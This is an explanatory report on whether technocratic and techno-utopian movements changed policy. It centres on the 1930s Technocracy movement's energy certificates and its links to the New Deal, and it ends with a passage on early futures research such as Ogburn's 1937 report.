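# What technocratic and techno-utopian movements did to technology policy

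## Who were these movements, and how can we tell whether they changed policy?

Since the First World War, a series of movements has held that engineers, computers or networks should do much of the work of politicians or make it unnecessary. The first began among American engineers who had watched the federal government organise industry for the war. Later ones formed around forecasting, computerised economic planning, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Their members agreed on little else. Some wanted the state to plan the whole economy, and others wanted it to stay out. They published constantly, so their beliefs are easy to find, but their influence on governments is harder to establish. Members of a movement tend to claim credit for any law that resembles their programme, though the resemblance can have many causes.

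### The movements in order of time

The modern use of the word "technocracy" dates from 1919, when William Henry Smyth, a consulting engineer in Berkeley, California, applied it to the American war economy. The government had pooled the country's scientific knowledge, technical skill and manpower for a single purpose. Smyth (1921), in *Technocracy*, proposed continuing the experiment in peacetime under a National Council of Scientists, "supreme over all other National Institutions". He called the result industrial democracy, and he objected to rule by any one class, including skilled workers. The word has since lost its democratic sense and now means rule by technical experts in place of, or above, elected politicians. A central bank that sets interest rates under an ordinary statute is not a technocracy in this sense, because elected politicians gave it that power and can take it back.

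Technocracy, with a capital T, was the North American movement that Howard Scott led from 1932. Scott and his followers wanted engineers to run the continent's production by measuring flows of energy. This would replace the "price system", their term for any economy that distributes goods through money and exchange. Scott thought political methods were useless for this purpose, so he appealed more to the public and other engineers than to Congress.

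In this report, "futurism" means futures research, the organised study of possible futures, which dates from the 1940s and is also called futurology or foresight. It is unrelated to Italian Futurism, the art movement that the poet F. T. Marinetti launched in 1909 in praise of speed and machines. Futures researchers worked in think tanks, universities and consultancies, and many wrote for officials and legislators. Some promoted technology assessment, the official study of a technology's likely effects to inform lawmakers.

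Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Cybernetic planners thought a government could use feedback models and computers to run an economy or a population policy in the same way. Small groups of scientists and managers tried to do so in the Soviet Union, Chile and China between the late 1950s and the early 1980s. They had to persuade a few ministers or party leaders but did not need a mass following.

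Many writers, programmers and lawyers around the early commercial internet were cyberlibertarians, who reversed the argument about the state. In the 1990s, they believed that the internet frees individuals and that states neither can nor should govern it. They addressed other internet users first, then Congress and the courts. Much of the legal argument concerned intermediary immunity, the rule that online services are generally not liable for what their users post.

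The last two movements in the series are active today. The AI safety movement is made up of people and organisations who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want rules to prevent it. Effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, were early funders of their work. Accelerationists believe AI developers should move as fast as possible with few legal limits. In the United States, the two camps often argue over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

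Technocracy is the view that technical experts should govern, while techno-utopianism is the belief that a technology will by itself bring about a much better society. Scott's followers held much of both views. The cyberlibertarians were techno-utopians who would have strongly opposed rule by engineers. Neither term fits the AI safety movement well, because its members expect great harm from the technology if nobody intervenes and mostly ask existing governments to act. However, critics call its reliance on experts technocratic.

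### What counts as a policy effect

A movement affected policy if a law, budget, agency or official decision would probably have been different without it. A movement's fame is a poor guide to its effect on policy. The New Atlantis, an American magazine about technology and society, has pointed out that people used the word "technocracy" less during the Second World War, just as a real technocracy was emerging.

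A movement can change policy in several ways. It can get officials to take up a question they would otherwise have left alone. Its members can supply the wording of a law, take office themselves, or persuade a government to found an institution. A movement can also change policy in ways it didn't want, when opponents who would otherwise have stayed inactive organise against it and win a rule of their own.

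Movements often have mixed results. The Townsend movement, which started in 1934, demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or older, funded by a sales tax. Congress never enacted the plan, but teaching notes from Manchester University credit the movement with influence on the Social Security Act of 1935. Counting only the demands Congress granted would therefore understate the movement's influence, while counting every old-age law passed would overstate it.

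Research on larger and more conventional movements gives some reason to expect effects on policy. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a 2010 review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues, reports that most studies find the largest movements had influence. That finding is of little help in judging a few dozen cyberneticians or a circle of forecasters, groups too small to worry legislators.

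### How a proposal becomes policy

A movement can win attention for an idea without getting a law passed. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a Brookings Institution report, Signé (2026) asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. The best-known answer comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on the American federal government.

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon described three "streams" in policymaking, which run separately and can start in any order. He rejected the idea of a fixed sequence in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from issue to issue, often after a disaster. In the proposal stream, specialists develop ideas slowly, often for some other purpose. The politics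 stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet in a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone has used them. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait with a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has come up.

The slow circulation of ideas matters most for movements with radical programmes. In the book extracts on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon compares ideas circulating among specialists to molecules in a "primeval soup", colliding and recombining for years. During this "softening up", researchers, congressional staff and lobbyists amend a proposal until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians. A movement that keeps a detailed proposal in circulation therefore has an advantage when a crisis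 comes. But by then many people have changed the proposal, and the version that passes may owe more to the committee staff than to the people who first thought of it.

Kingdon's account is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a testable theory, because almost any success can be explained afterward as someone using a policy window. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that set out to apply the account. They also concede the long-standing complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on definitions.

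Kingdon explains when policy changes but says less about how much. Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) is more useful for that. It separates a policy's goal, the instrument that serves the goal, and the setting of the instrument. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the old, the instrument might be a state pension and the setting would be the weekly amount. Raising the amount is a first-order change. Replacing the pension with another instrument for the same goal is a second-order change. A third-order change alters the goals themselves, along with the instruments and settings, and is rare.

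Hall's main example is Britain between 1970 and 1989. British governments had followed Keynesian economics, using taxes and public spending to hold down unemployment. After Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, the government moved to monetarism, which attributes inflation to excessive growth in the money supply, and inflation replaced unemployment as the main concern. Politicians and journalists brought about this shift, after visible policy failures and an election. Expert opinion did not cause it, since most government economists were about as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970. Officials had more influence over the smaller changes. For instance, Treasury officials devised a system of cash limits on public spending before the Labour government of 1974 took office, and offered it to the chancellor when a suitable problem arose.

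Most of the movements in this history wanted a third-order change. They wanted different goals, or different people choosing them. A government can adopt a movement's instrument (a survey, a forecasting office, a computer network) and leave the goals unchanged. That is still a policy effect, though a much smaller one than the movement wanted.

### Four questions to ask of any claim

Political scientists who study protest can sometimes use statistics to tell whether a movement changed policy. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2012), in *The complex agenda-setting power of protest*, recommend tracking political attention over time while controlling for the agendas of other actors inside and outside the political system. A single statute does not provide data over time, so the remaining option is to follow the decision step by step through the records, a method known as process tracing, and test rival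 explanations at each step. Each claim of influence is then tested against four questions.

1. Did the idea come before the decision? TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, advises evaluators to draw up a timeline early. The timeline shows what preceded what, and it brings up other major events that could have shaped the outcome. It has to go back far enough to catch the idea's first appearance, which may be well before the movement's.
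2. Is there a documentary trail? Drafts, memoranda, testimony and appointment records are worth more than a founder's memoirs. Hall warns that ideas "do not leave much of a trail when they shift", so a missing trail cannot prove that a movement had no effect. It does leave the claim unproven.
3. Would the government probably have made the decision anyway? This is the hardest of the four. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, notes that ideas are unusually difficult to measure and often go together with other possible causes. The best evidence is usually a comparison, either with a similar government that lacked the movement or with what officials were already planning.
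4. Did the result last? An agency that closes after three years was still an effect, but it should not weigh as much as one that outlives its founders.

Four rival explanations often come up under the third question. Companies or unions may have wanted the measure for profit. A war or a slump may have forced the government to act, whether or not it had a theory. A party may have come to power already committed to the policy. And the idea may be older than the movement. For example, the belief that experts should find and remove waste was common in American public life for decades before Scott became famous. Chicago's city government opened an Efficiency Division in 1910, and Massachusetts set up a Commission on Economy and Efficiency in 1912. An official in the 1930s who talked like a Technocrat could have learned those ideas from either body rather than from the movement.

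These explanations do not rule out a movement's influence. Hall found that monetarism appealed to Conservatives partly because it gave them a new rationale for measures they had long supported, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. On that evidence alone, monetarism might only have justified policies they would have pursued anyway. But Hall also compares Thatcher with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974, who had won office on similar promises to lower inflation, cut taxes and reduce the role of the state. When recession loomed, Heath reversed course and Thatcher did not. Hall attributes this partly to what Thatcher had learned from Heath's experience, and partly to her having a worked-out theory with which to answer the people demanding a reversal. Two prime ministers are a small sample, but the comparison shows that we can look for an idea's effect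 at the point when following it becomes politically difficult.

Policy changes often have several causes, and nobody can weigh them exactly. *Agenda-Setting: The Universal Service Case*, a study in the Virginia Tech archive, examines why subsidised telephone service survived the revision of American telecommunications policy even though some policymakers preferred to leave it to the market. It lists three causes: a redefinition of the issue using the compelling image of an "information superhighway", the support of rural senators, and presidential leadership. The futuristic image may well have helped, but rural senators had voters who wanted affordable telephones, and would presumably have supported the subsidy without the image.

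### An invented example

Suppose engineers in some country start a Grid League in 1950. In a 1951 pamphlet, they demand that a board of engineers replace the minister in running the electricity supply and publish a yearly forecast of demand. In January 1953, a blackout hits the capital. The next year, parliament passes an Electricity Act that creates a planning office inside the ministry and requires the office to publish a yearly forecast. The League declares victory in its newsletter.

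The evidence that the League influenced policy is stronger for the forecast than for the planning office. The ministry's own staff had recommended a planning office in 1948, two years before the League existed, but nobody had proposed a forecast before the pamphlet. The drafting file contains a copy of the pamphlet with the paragraph on the forecast underlined, and the Act repeats the pamphlet's definition of "demand" almost word for word.

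Both main parties promised a planning office after the blackout, and the power companies wanted one too. A neighbouring country with no League suffered the same blackout and set up its own office within a year, but never published a forecast. So parliament would probably have created the office even without the League, but probably without the duty to publish a forecast. A later government repealed that duty in 1960, but the office still exists.

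The League's effect on policy was therefore limited to one clause, which was in force for six years. In Kingdon's terms, the blackout opened a policy window and the League had a paragraph ready. In Hall's terms, the government gained a policy instrument but kept its goals, and the minister continued to run the electricity supply.

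## Did the Technocracy movement of the 1930s shape the New Deal?

There is little sign that Howard Scott or his followers in the Technocracy movement influenced the New Deal, the programme of relief, public works and regulation that President Franklin Roosevelt began in March 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. The movement had been front-page news across the country two months earlier, and much of what Roosevelt did resembled what a Technocrat might have wanted, including economic planning, public power stations, limits on working hours, and pensions that took older people out of the labour market. But nearly all the ideas behind these measures were older than the movement. The official decisions that most clearly resulted from the movement were made against it. Canada banned it in 1940, and an American war agency got rid of one of its founders partly because he belonged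 to it.

### Machines, jobs and buying power

The Technocrats thought the Depression was the start of a permanent breakdown. Scott and M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Columbia University, gave their reasons in a 1934 textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*. Supporters later put it online, with a few modern insertions, as the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010). The textbook argues that for most of history people could produce more only by working more hours, so it made sense to share out goods through wages, but that machines driven by coal, oil and water power had ended that connection within the previous two decades. Output could now rise while hours of work fell.

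Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make 1,000 radios a week, and new machines let 60 people make 1,500. The factory has 50 per cent more radios to sell, but its wage bill has dropped by 40 per cent. If every industry does the same, wage earners as a group can no longer buy what they make. Goods pile up, factories close, and the closures reduce buying power further.

The usual reply is that the missing wages go to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, and that these people spend or invest the money, which creates jobs elsewhere. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, accepted in 1930 that machines were displacing workers faster than industry could absorb them, but he called this a temporary maladjustment. The Technocrats thought it was permanent. Amanda Ciafone's *The Industrial Scrap Heap* describes the charts they used as evidence, which showed American industrial employment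 peaking in 1918 and production peaking in 1929. The Technocrats said that new industries had absorbed the displaced workers for a while, but that productivity was now rising too quickly for this to continue.

Later evidence is against them. In *The Media is the Measure*, Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009) used the number of new technical books published each year to estimate when technologies reached the market. They found that new technology tended to raise American employment between 1909 and 1949, mainly through electrical goods and motor vehicles. The result held when they allowed for the peculiarities of 1934 to 1939. Because it is an average across the economy, particular workers could still have suffered badly, such as the older typesetters who lost their jobs to the Linotype machine.

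Scott's figures were unreliable. Time magazine reported in December 1932 that his office had charts of about 50 industries ready to show, spoke of 300 "too significant for revelation", and promised 3,000. Paul Temple's hostile Marxist critique, *Technocracy: A Totalitarian Fantasy* (1944), cites Scott's claim that a road-building machine could lay eight miles a day with two workers. Scott had left out the 35 trucks that supplied the machine and the labourers who built its feeder lanes.

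Little of the diagnosis was new. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of scientific management, had timed and rearranged factory tasks to get more from each hour of work, and believed this would raise wages too. His follower Henry Gantt came to think that the way owners ran industry for profit caused more waste than anything inside the factory, and he organised engineers to campaign for political change. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that owners deliberately held output below capacity to keep prices up. He thought a "soviet of technicians" could in principle take over because engineers, unlike owners, knew how to run the plants, but he saw no prospect of it happening soon.

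Scott knew Veblen in New York. In 1919 he became chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a small group of Veblen's friends and other professionals who planned to survey the energy and waste in American industry. The group broke up in 1921 with the survey unfinished. Scott's main addition to Veblen's ideas was the claim that energy could replace money as the measure of all goods.

### How energy certificates would have worked

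The Technocrats wanted to abolish money and issue each adult with energy certificates. Every two years, a board called the Continental Control would estimate how much energy North America could use. It would first set aside enough for new factories, roads, houses, schools, hospitals and the care of children. Adults would share the rest equally. For example, if the budget were 500 billion units and shared needs took 200 billion, the remaining 300 billion would give each of 10 million adults 30,000 units, whether working or retired.

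The certificates were blank slips in a booklet, like cheques. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, explains how a code on each slip would show the holder's sex, age group, district and job. Only the holder could use the slip. Nobody could sell, lend or give away their units, and a thief would gain nothing by taking them.

The price of an article would be the energy used to make it. If the shoe industry used 20 million units to produce a million pairs, a pair would cost 20 units. The buyer would sign a slip, a machine in the shop would print the item and its cost on the slip, and the buyer's balance would fall from 30,000 to 29,980. In Fezer's illustration, a man with 13,090 units buys a pair of size 11 shoes for 23 units.

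The sale would cancel those units, so the shop could not spend them, save them or lend them at interest, as it could with money. The shop would send the used slip to a central office, which would add up purchases by product, region, age and occupation, and adjust production to match. The *Study Course* compares this office to the control panel of a power station. Fezer noted that officials could also use the slips to follow a person's movements across the continent.

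Any units left at the end of the period would expire. The Technocrats blamed slumps partly on people who saved money when factories needed them to spend it, and saw no need for savings if everyone had an income for life. The *Study Course* set the period at two years because some crops, including Cuban sugar cane, took more than one year to grow. Fezer put it at 14 or 15 months. If each adult in the example let 4,000 units lapse, the continent would use 40 billion fewer units than budgeted and leave that fuel in the ground.

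### What energy prices could not settle

Prices based on energy could not respond to shortages of other things, such as skilled labour. Suppose a machine-sewn coat is priced at 50 units of energy and a hand-sewn coat at 20. The hand-sewn coat has the lower price because energy prices take almost no account of labour. Fezer put human effort at under 2 per cent of all the energy used and left it out of the calculation. At 20 units, a million people want the hand-sewn coat, but there are only enough tailors to make 100,000. A shop that used money would raise the price until only 100,000 buyers remained, and the higher price would encourage more people to become tailors. The Technocrats could not raise it because the 20 units were a physical measurement, so somebody would have to ration the coats by queue, lottery or official favour.

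The same difficulty arises earlier in production. If a telephone cable and a batch of saucepans each take 1,000 units of energy and a tonne of copper, and only one tonne is available, planners cannot use energy prices to choose between them, because the prices are identical. Temple made this objection in 1944, pointing out that a planner must also consider machinery, raw materials and the types of labour available.

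The Technocrats had a partial way to find out what people wanted. The used slips would quickly show if size 11 shoes were selling out, and factories could make more. But the slips would record only what people bought at fixed prices from the goods already in the shops, so they could not show how much else a buyer would have given up for a hand-sewn coat, or whether anyone wanted a product that did not exist yet.

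The Technocrats' main defence of energy certificates was that machines had made everything abundant. Fezer conceded that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". But if everything were abundant, nobody would need certificates. The scheme suits only a world where energy is scarce and nothing else is. Engineers have nevertheless returned to the idea, and *From technocracy to net energy analysis* (Berndt, 1982) treats Technocracy as one of several "recurring energy theories of value".

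### Four days of four hours

The most attractive part of the plan was how little people would work. Adults would work only between the ages of 25 and 45, for four hours a day, with four days on and three days off. In its chapter on industrial design, the *Study Course* gives a total of 660 hours a year, with a 78-day holiday, though it says people would have to work six or eight hours a day during an initial period of rebuilding.

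The Technocrats designed the schedule to keep machines busy as well as to give people leisure. They noticed that most equipment stood idle most of the time, and they thought cars were in use for about 5 per cent of the day. They therefore divided workers into seven groups that started their four working days at different times. Four-sevenths of the workforce would be on duty each day, in six shifts covering all 24 hours. Fewer machines could then do the same work, and beaches and trains would no longer be crowded at weekends.

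Under Technocracy's plan, citizens would not elect their leaders and would influence the system only through what they bought. The *Study Course* says that concepts of equality and democracy had been "found totally lacking". The plan took the Bell telephone company as its model because superiors who understood the work promoted its engineers. Each industry and public service would have a director, and about a hundred directors would form the Continental Control. They would fill vacancies in their own ranks and choose a Continental Director, whom only a two-thirds majority of them could remove.

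### From the front page to a Canadian ban

Scott resumed his energy survey with help from Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering who gave him a room at Columbia. About three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen worked on the charts. The New York Times first reported on the project on 16 June 1932, and between December and February it ran more than 100 articles that mentioned Technocracy. Time's *Technocracy's Week*, from January 1933, describes a new dance named after the movement and a Technocratic Party in Chicago.

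By then, reporters were looking into Scott's past. He had let people believe he was a distinguished engineer with a German degree. *Time* found that he had run a small floor-polish business and had been dropped from a wartime nitrates project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, after he spent months failing to build a furnace. Some professors at Ohio State University withdrew their sponsorship of his lecture there.

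Scott tried to answer his critics on 13 January 1933 at the Hotel Pierre in New York. He spoke to 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists, and to a national radio audience. According to a transcript published by his supporters, he spent most of the address on energy statistics and warned that 20 million Americans could be out of work within eighteen months, up from about 13 million at the time. He offered no programme, and near the end he said, "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power". The transcript may make him sound more coherent than he was, since its wording differs from the rambling sentences that American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* quotes from the same speech.

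The address was a disaster. Within days, Rautenstrauch and the president of Columbia had distanced the university from Scott, and members of Congress were making jokes about him. The American Engineering Council, which spoke for the profession, accused the Technocrats of unprofessional conduct, questionable data and unwarranted conclusions. The accusation was especially damaging because the Technocrats wanted engineers to take over.

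The movement split the same month. Harold Loeb, a writer, led the more moderate Continental Committee on Technocracy, while Scott and Hubbert formed Technocracy Inc. The Continental Committee announced that it had 250,000 members and more than seventy local units, according to a 1933 newspaper report, *Technocrats Today*. American Heritage also gives 250,000 as the upper limit for membership of all the technocracy clubs, a figure that may well come from the committee's own claim. The committee collapsed in October 1936. Technocracy Inc. lasted much longer, especially on the West Coast. Its officers wore matching grey suits, its members saluted Scott, and it kept announcing dates for the collapse of the price system.

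Technocracy Inc. also had branches in Canada, where it opposed the country's part in the Second World War. The Canadian government banned it in 1940. That October, police arrested several members, including Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor who had led the branch in Regina, Saskatchewan. The government lifted the ban in 1943, by which time the organisation supported the war and wanted to conscript everyone and everything for it. Haldeman has recently become better known as the grandfather of Elon Musk, who ran a drive to cut the American government in 2025. The ban is evidence that the movement influenced policy, because it was a formal government decision made in response to Technocracy, but Haldeman's relation to Musk is not.

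### The thirty-hour bill

In December 1932, at the height of the craze, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill to bar from interstate trade any goods made by people who worked more than thirty hours a week. The Senate passed it 53 to 30 the following April. Black's supporters reasoned much as Scott did. Ciafone reports that all the labour witnesses who spoke for the bill blamed unemployment on machines and warned of "a permanent army of the unemployed" if hours did not fall.

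But unions had been saying this for years. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, published *Unemployment and the Machine* in 1925 and demanded a six-hour day. In 1928 the president of the American Federation of Labor, which was already campaigning for a five-day week, called displacement by machines one of the most important problems facing workers. The publicity around Technocracy may have made a few senators more receptive, but Black had an argument and a powerful lobby without it. His bill also kept wages and prices, so by Scott's reasoning it could not have worked for long.

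Roosevelt thought Black's bill was too rigid, and his advisers prepared an alternative. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a code that set minimum wages and maximum hours, subject to the president's approval. It also gave workers the right to organise. Businesses had a large part in writing the codes, many of which set a forty-hour week. The codes often let firms limit production and hold up prices, as Veblen had accused owners of doing. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935. In 1938, Congress made forty hours the eventual standard for much of industry, with extra pay for overtime. Unions, trade associations and the courts all influenced the move from Black's bill to the forty-hour week, but Technocrats had no obvious part in it.

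### Planners, farmers and a dam site

The dates count against the broadest claim for the movement, that it gave the New Deal the idea of economic planning. In the history thesis *Lewis L. Lorwin and "The Promise of Planning"*, Misukiewicz (2015) finds that company boards, universities, churches and unions began calling for planning in 1931, a year before most Americans had heard of Scott. Gerald Swope, the president of General Electric, wanted business leaders to manage output together with the government. The historian Charles Beard wanted to turn large industries into publicly directed utilities. Both could point to the planned economy of the First World War, and many Americans were impressed or alarmed by Soviet planning. Roosevelt had promised economic planning during his election campaign.

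Several leading figures in the Department of Agriculture admired Veblen, including the secretary, Henry Wallace, his assistant secretary, Rexford Tugwell, and the economist Mordecai Ezekiel. Their interest in Veblen does not mean they took anything from Scott, since they could read Veblen for themselves. Historians still argue about how much even Veblen affected their decisions. The department's main policy in 1933 was to pay farmers to grow less so that crop prices would rise, which a Technocrat would have seen as a deliberate attack on abundance to rescue the price system.

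Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in May 1933 as a public corporation to build dams and sell electricity. Engineers ran much of it, and it took over the works at Muscle Shoals, where Scott had once been employed. This coincidence is little evidence of Technocracy's influence, because Senator George Norris of Nebraska had fought for public power at Muscle Shoals through the 1920s. Congress passed his bills in 1928 and 1931, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover blocked them. Roosevelt supported the idea, so the change of president is enough to explain the new agency.

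There was some overlap in people between the movement and the New Deal. In a transcript on LittleSis' *Technocracy, Inc*, Hubbert lists the Technical Alliance's organisers, including Benton MacKaye, a forester who worked for the TVA in the mid-1930s, and Leland Olds, a statistician who later chaired the Federal Power Commission. Both had belonged to a circle around Veblen that dissolved more than a decade before the New Deal. Their careers suggest that Scott and some of Roosevelt's officials got their ideas from that same circle. Showing that the movement itself affected the TVA would require more direct evidence, such as a Technocratic proposal in the agency's planning files.

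### The study of technological unemployment

The National Research Project comes closest to what the Technocrats wanted from government. Harry Hopkins, who headed the New Deal's main jobs program, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), sponsored it in 1935 to study how new industrial techniques affected employment. It covered many industries, as Scott's survey was supposed to do. Roosevelt also took job losses from machines seriously. He told reporters that year that returning to 1929 production levels would employ only about 80 per cent of the unemployed, because machines had become so efficient.

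The movement could have influenced the project by making technological unemployment a well-known subject. Alexopoulos and Cohen counted 13 New York Times articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1920s and 355 in the 1930s. Some of that increase must have come from coverage of Scott. But a total for the whole decade cannot separate his effect from the Depression's, which would have made any explanation of unemployment more newsworthy.

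Official interest was also much older. The first report of the federal Bureau of Labor, in 1886, blamed machinery for unemployment during depressions. A committee under President Hoover used the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1929 and asked for "continuing attention" to it, according to Ciafone. After several more years of mass unemployment, a government that employed millions of people on relief had good reason to study the question, including in a 1937 federal report on inventions. The Technocrats may have helped keep the subject in the news, but it is hard to believe that Hopkins would have ignored it without them.

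### Hubbert's wartime post

The best case that a Technocrat influenced policy through a government job is M. King Hubbert's. During the Second World War he became a senior analyst at the Board of Economic Warfare, which controlled exports and bought strategic materials abroad. He had spent years thinking about a continent's supplies of minerals and fuel, so the agency was a natural place for a Technocrat to try the movement's methods.

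Hubbert soon lost his wartime post at the Board, partly because of his connection with Technocracy Inc. In the transcript on LittleSis, a questioner presses him about the origins of the Technical Alliance. The post was the one official position from which he might have applied his interest in the limits of energy supply, but there is no sign that the Board adopted energy accounting or anything else from the *Study Course*. That interest outlasted the movement. Hubbert went to work for the oil company Shell, and in 1956 he published his famous forecast that oil production would peak and then decline.

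### Social Security and the Townsend movement

The Social Security Act of 1935 created federal old-age pensions and supported unemployment insurance. One of its purposes, which Technocrats would have liked, was to open up jobs for younger people by retiring older workers. A member of the committee that designed the act described a plan to take workers "out of the labor market when they were superannuated", meaning when employers considered them too old.

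Ciafone shows that this reasoning was common before the Technocrats took it up. In 1921 the Ohio and Illinois labour federations demanded help for old workers on the "scrap heap". Abraham Epstein, a leading campaigner for pensions, wrote in 1922 that industry replaced ageing workers the way it replaced worn-out machines. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, a mutual-aid society, put on a play about the hardships of old age and asked the audience to join its pension league. Even some employers liked pensions, because they made it easier to remove slower workers. By the early 1930s, thirty states had pensions of some kind for poor older people.

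The argument was more persuasive than accurate. In the 1930 census, 70 per cent of men aged 65 to 69 said they were still working, though often on farms. But unions, reformers and employers had all been using the argument for their own purposes for at least a decade by the time Scott became famous.

The movement may have had some indirect influence through its older supporters. According to Akin's history of the Technocrats, which Ciafone cites, older people were conspicuous among them, and many later became involved in the Townsend movement. Francis Townsend's followers also believed that modern machines needed fewer workers, and their slogan was "Youth for Work, Age for Leisure". Pensioners would have had to spend each month's payment before the next one arrived, a rule similar to the expiry of energy certificates. Townsend was otherwise much more conventional and wanted to keep money,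 wages and private business.

Townsend's campaign did put pressure on Congress, but the argument that Technocracy contributed to Social Security by training some of his supporters is weak. People over sixty who had lost their jobs had an obvious reason to join a movement that promised them $200 a month, whether or not they had attended Technocracy's lectures on energy. The Act also fell far short of equal shares for all. Workers and employers paid for the old-age pensions through a payroll tax, the amounts depended on past wages, and the scheme left out farm and domestic workers.

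Social Security helped end the push for a thirty-hour week. Ciafone draws on the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, who argues that Roosevelt used pensions to satisfy labour and weaken the demand for shorter hours. The Technocrats had wanted people to have more leisure throughout their working lives and then retire at 45, but American workers got most of their leisure in retirement, from the age of 65.

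### Why the movement lost its chance

One explanation for Technocracy's decline is that the New Deal won over its supporters. Roosevelt offered jobs, public works and planning at once, without asking anyone to give up money or elections. Temple wrote that Technocracy "choked off in 1933" when the New Deal drew the public's attention. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream*, rejects this view and argues that the Technocrats failed because they never produced a workable theory for bringing about political change.

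The dates support Akin's account, at least for the first collapse. Columbia, the press and the engineering profession turned on Scott in January 1933. Roosevelt did not take office until 4 March, and few people knew what he would do. The New Deal could have drawn away Loeb's moderates over the next three years, since they were closer to ordinary reformers and had less reason to wait for a total breakdown. It explains the decline of Technocracy Inc. less well. According to American Heritage, technocracy clubs survived, and even grew, until the Second World War, while Roosevelt was in office. Technocracy Inc.'s steady decline came only after 1948.

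Akin's explanation also accounts for the movement's lack of results when it was most popular. In early 1933, Congress was ready to pass laws it would have rejected a few years earlier, which Kingdon would call an open policy window. Black had a bill ready that set a single limit on working hours. Scott had no bill, and he told a national audience that he had no theory of taking power. Technocracy Inc. then kept out of party politics and waited for the price system to fail by itself. Its members spent their evenings on a course that, by Temple's count, began with about 120 pages of physics, biology and industrial history, while Townsend's supporters collected signatures to send to Congress.

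## Did futurists leave anything behind in government?

Futures researchers left more behind in government than the Technocrats did. They probably persuaded the House of Representatives to adopt a rule, and they helped design an agency that advised Congress for more than twenty years. Several European parliaments have similar bodies. But all of these existed to give advice, and it is hard to find decisions that depended on it. The Italian Futurists, who share only a name with these researchers, achieved almost none of their much larger ambitions.

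### Marinetti and Mussolini

Marinetti published his manifesto on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* in February 1909. In it he praised speed, factories and war, and called for museums and libraries to be destroyed. The American investor Marc Andreessen borrowed from it for his own manifesto in 2023. In 1918 Marinetti founded a Futurist Political Party, which wanted to abolish the Senate, end the power of the Catholic Church and make divorce easy. It also wanted more engineers and industrialists in parliament. If that parliament failed, voters would elect a government of twenty technicians instead.

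The Futurists joined Benito Mussolini's new Fascist movement in 1919, and Marinetti stood with him for parliament in Milan that November. Their list won fewer than 5,000 votes. Marinetti left the movement the next year, when Mussolini began courting the monarchy and the Church, but he later reconciled with the dictatorship and accepted a seat in its Royal Academy.

Mussolini's regime kept the Senate, and in 1929 it signed a treaty with the pope that confirmed Catholicism as the state religion. Italy did not legalise divorce until 1970. The regime did decree the eight-hour working day the Futurists had wanted, in 1923, but the metalworkers' union had already won one from employers in 1919.

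### Ogburn's thirteen inventions

In the United States, official forecasting grew out of the New Deal's planning agencies. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thought that laws and customs adapt to new machines only after a damaging delay. He directed a study of the problem for Roosevelt's planning body, the National Resources Committee, which published it as *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). The report ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, and Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

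Ogburn's case for forecasting depended on inventions spreading slowly. The report looked at 19 inventions from 1888 to 1913 that had been voted the most useful. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper feature of the time, gives the averages as 24 years from a first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to commercial success, and another 12 to important use. That makes about 50 years, so most inventions that would matter in 1987 should already have existed in some form in 1937, and governments had time to prepare.

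The weakness in this argument is that all 19 inventions had succeeded. No one could use the average to pick out the next success from thousands of patents that would fail. Some inventions also developed much faster than the average. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years later.

The report urged planners to start work at once on 13 inventions. Eight became common in American life: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber, television and facsimile transmission (though most offices had no fax machine until the 1980s). Prefabricated houses and trailers sold but didn't change how most people lived. The aircraft that could climb steeply was the helicopter, which few people travel in. Petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture",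 or growing crops without soil, stayed marginal in the United States. Eight out of 13 is respectable, but several of the eight were already on sale in 1937. The list also left out antibiotics, the jet engine, nuclear power and the computer.

Ogburn's most serious warning was about the mechanical cotton picker. He asked whether surplus workers from the South would flood northern and western cities, and whether governments would "plan and act in time". Manufacturers began selling the machines in quantity in the late 1940s, and by about 1970 machines picked nearly all American cotton. The federal government had made no plan for the millions of black southerners who moved north and west in those decades, although many of them left for factory jobs before the machines came.

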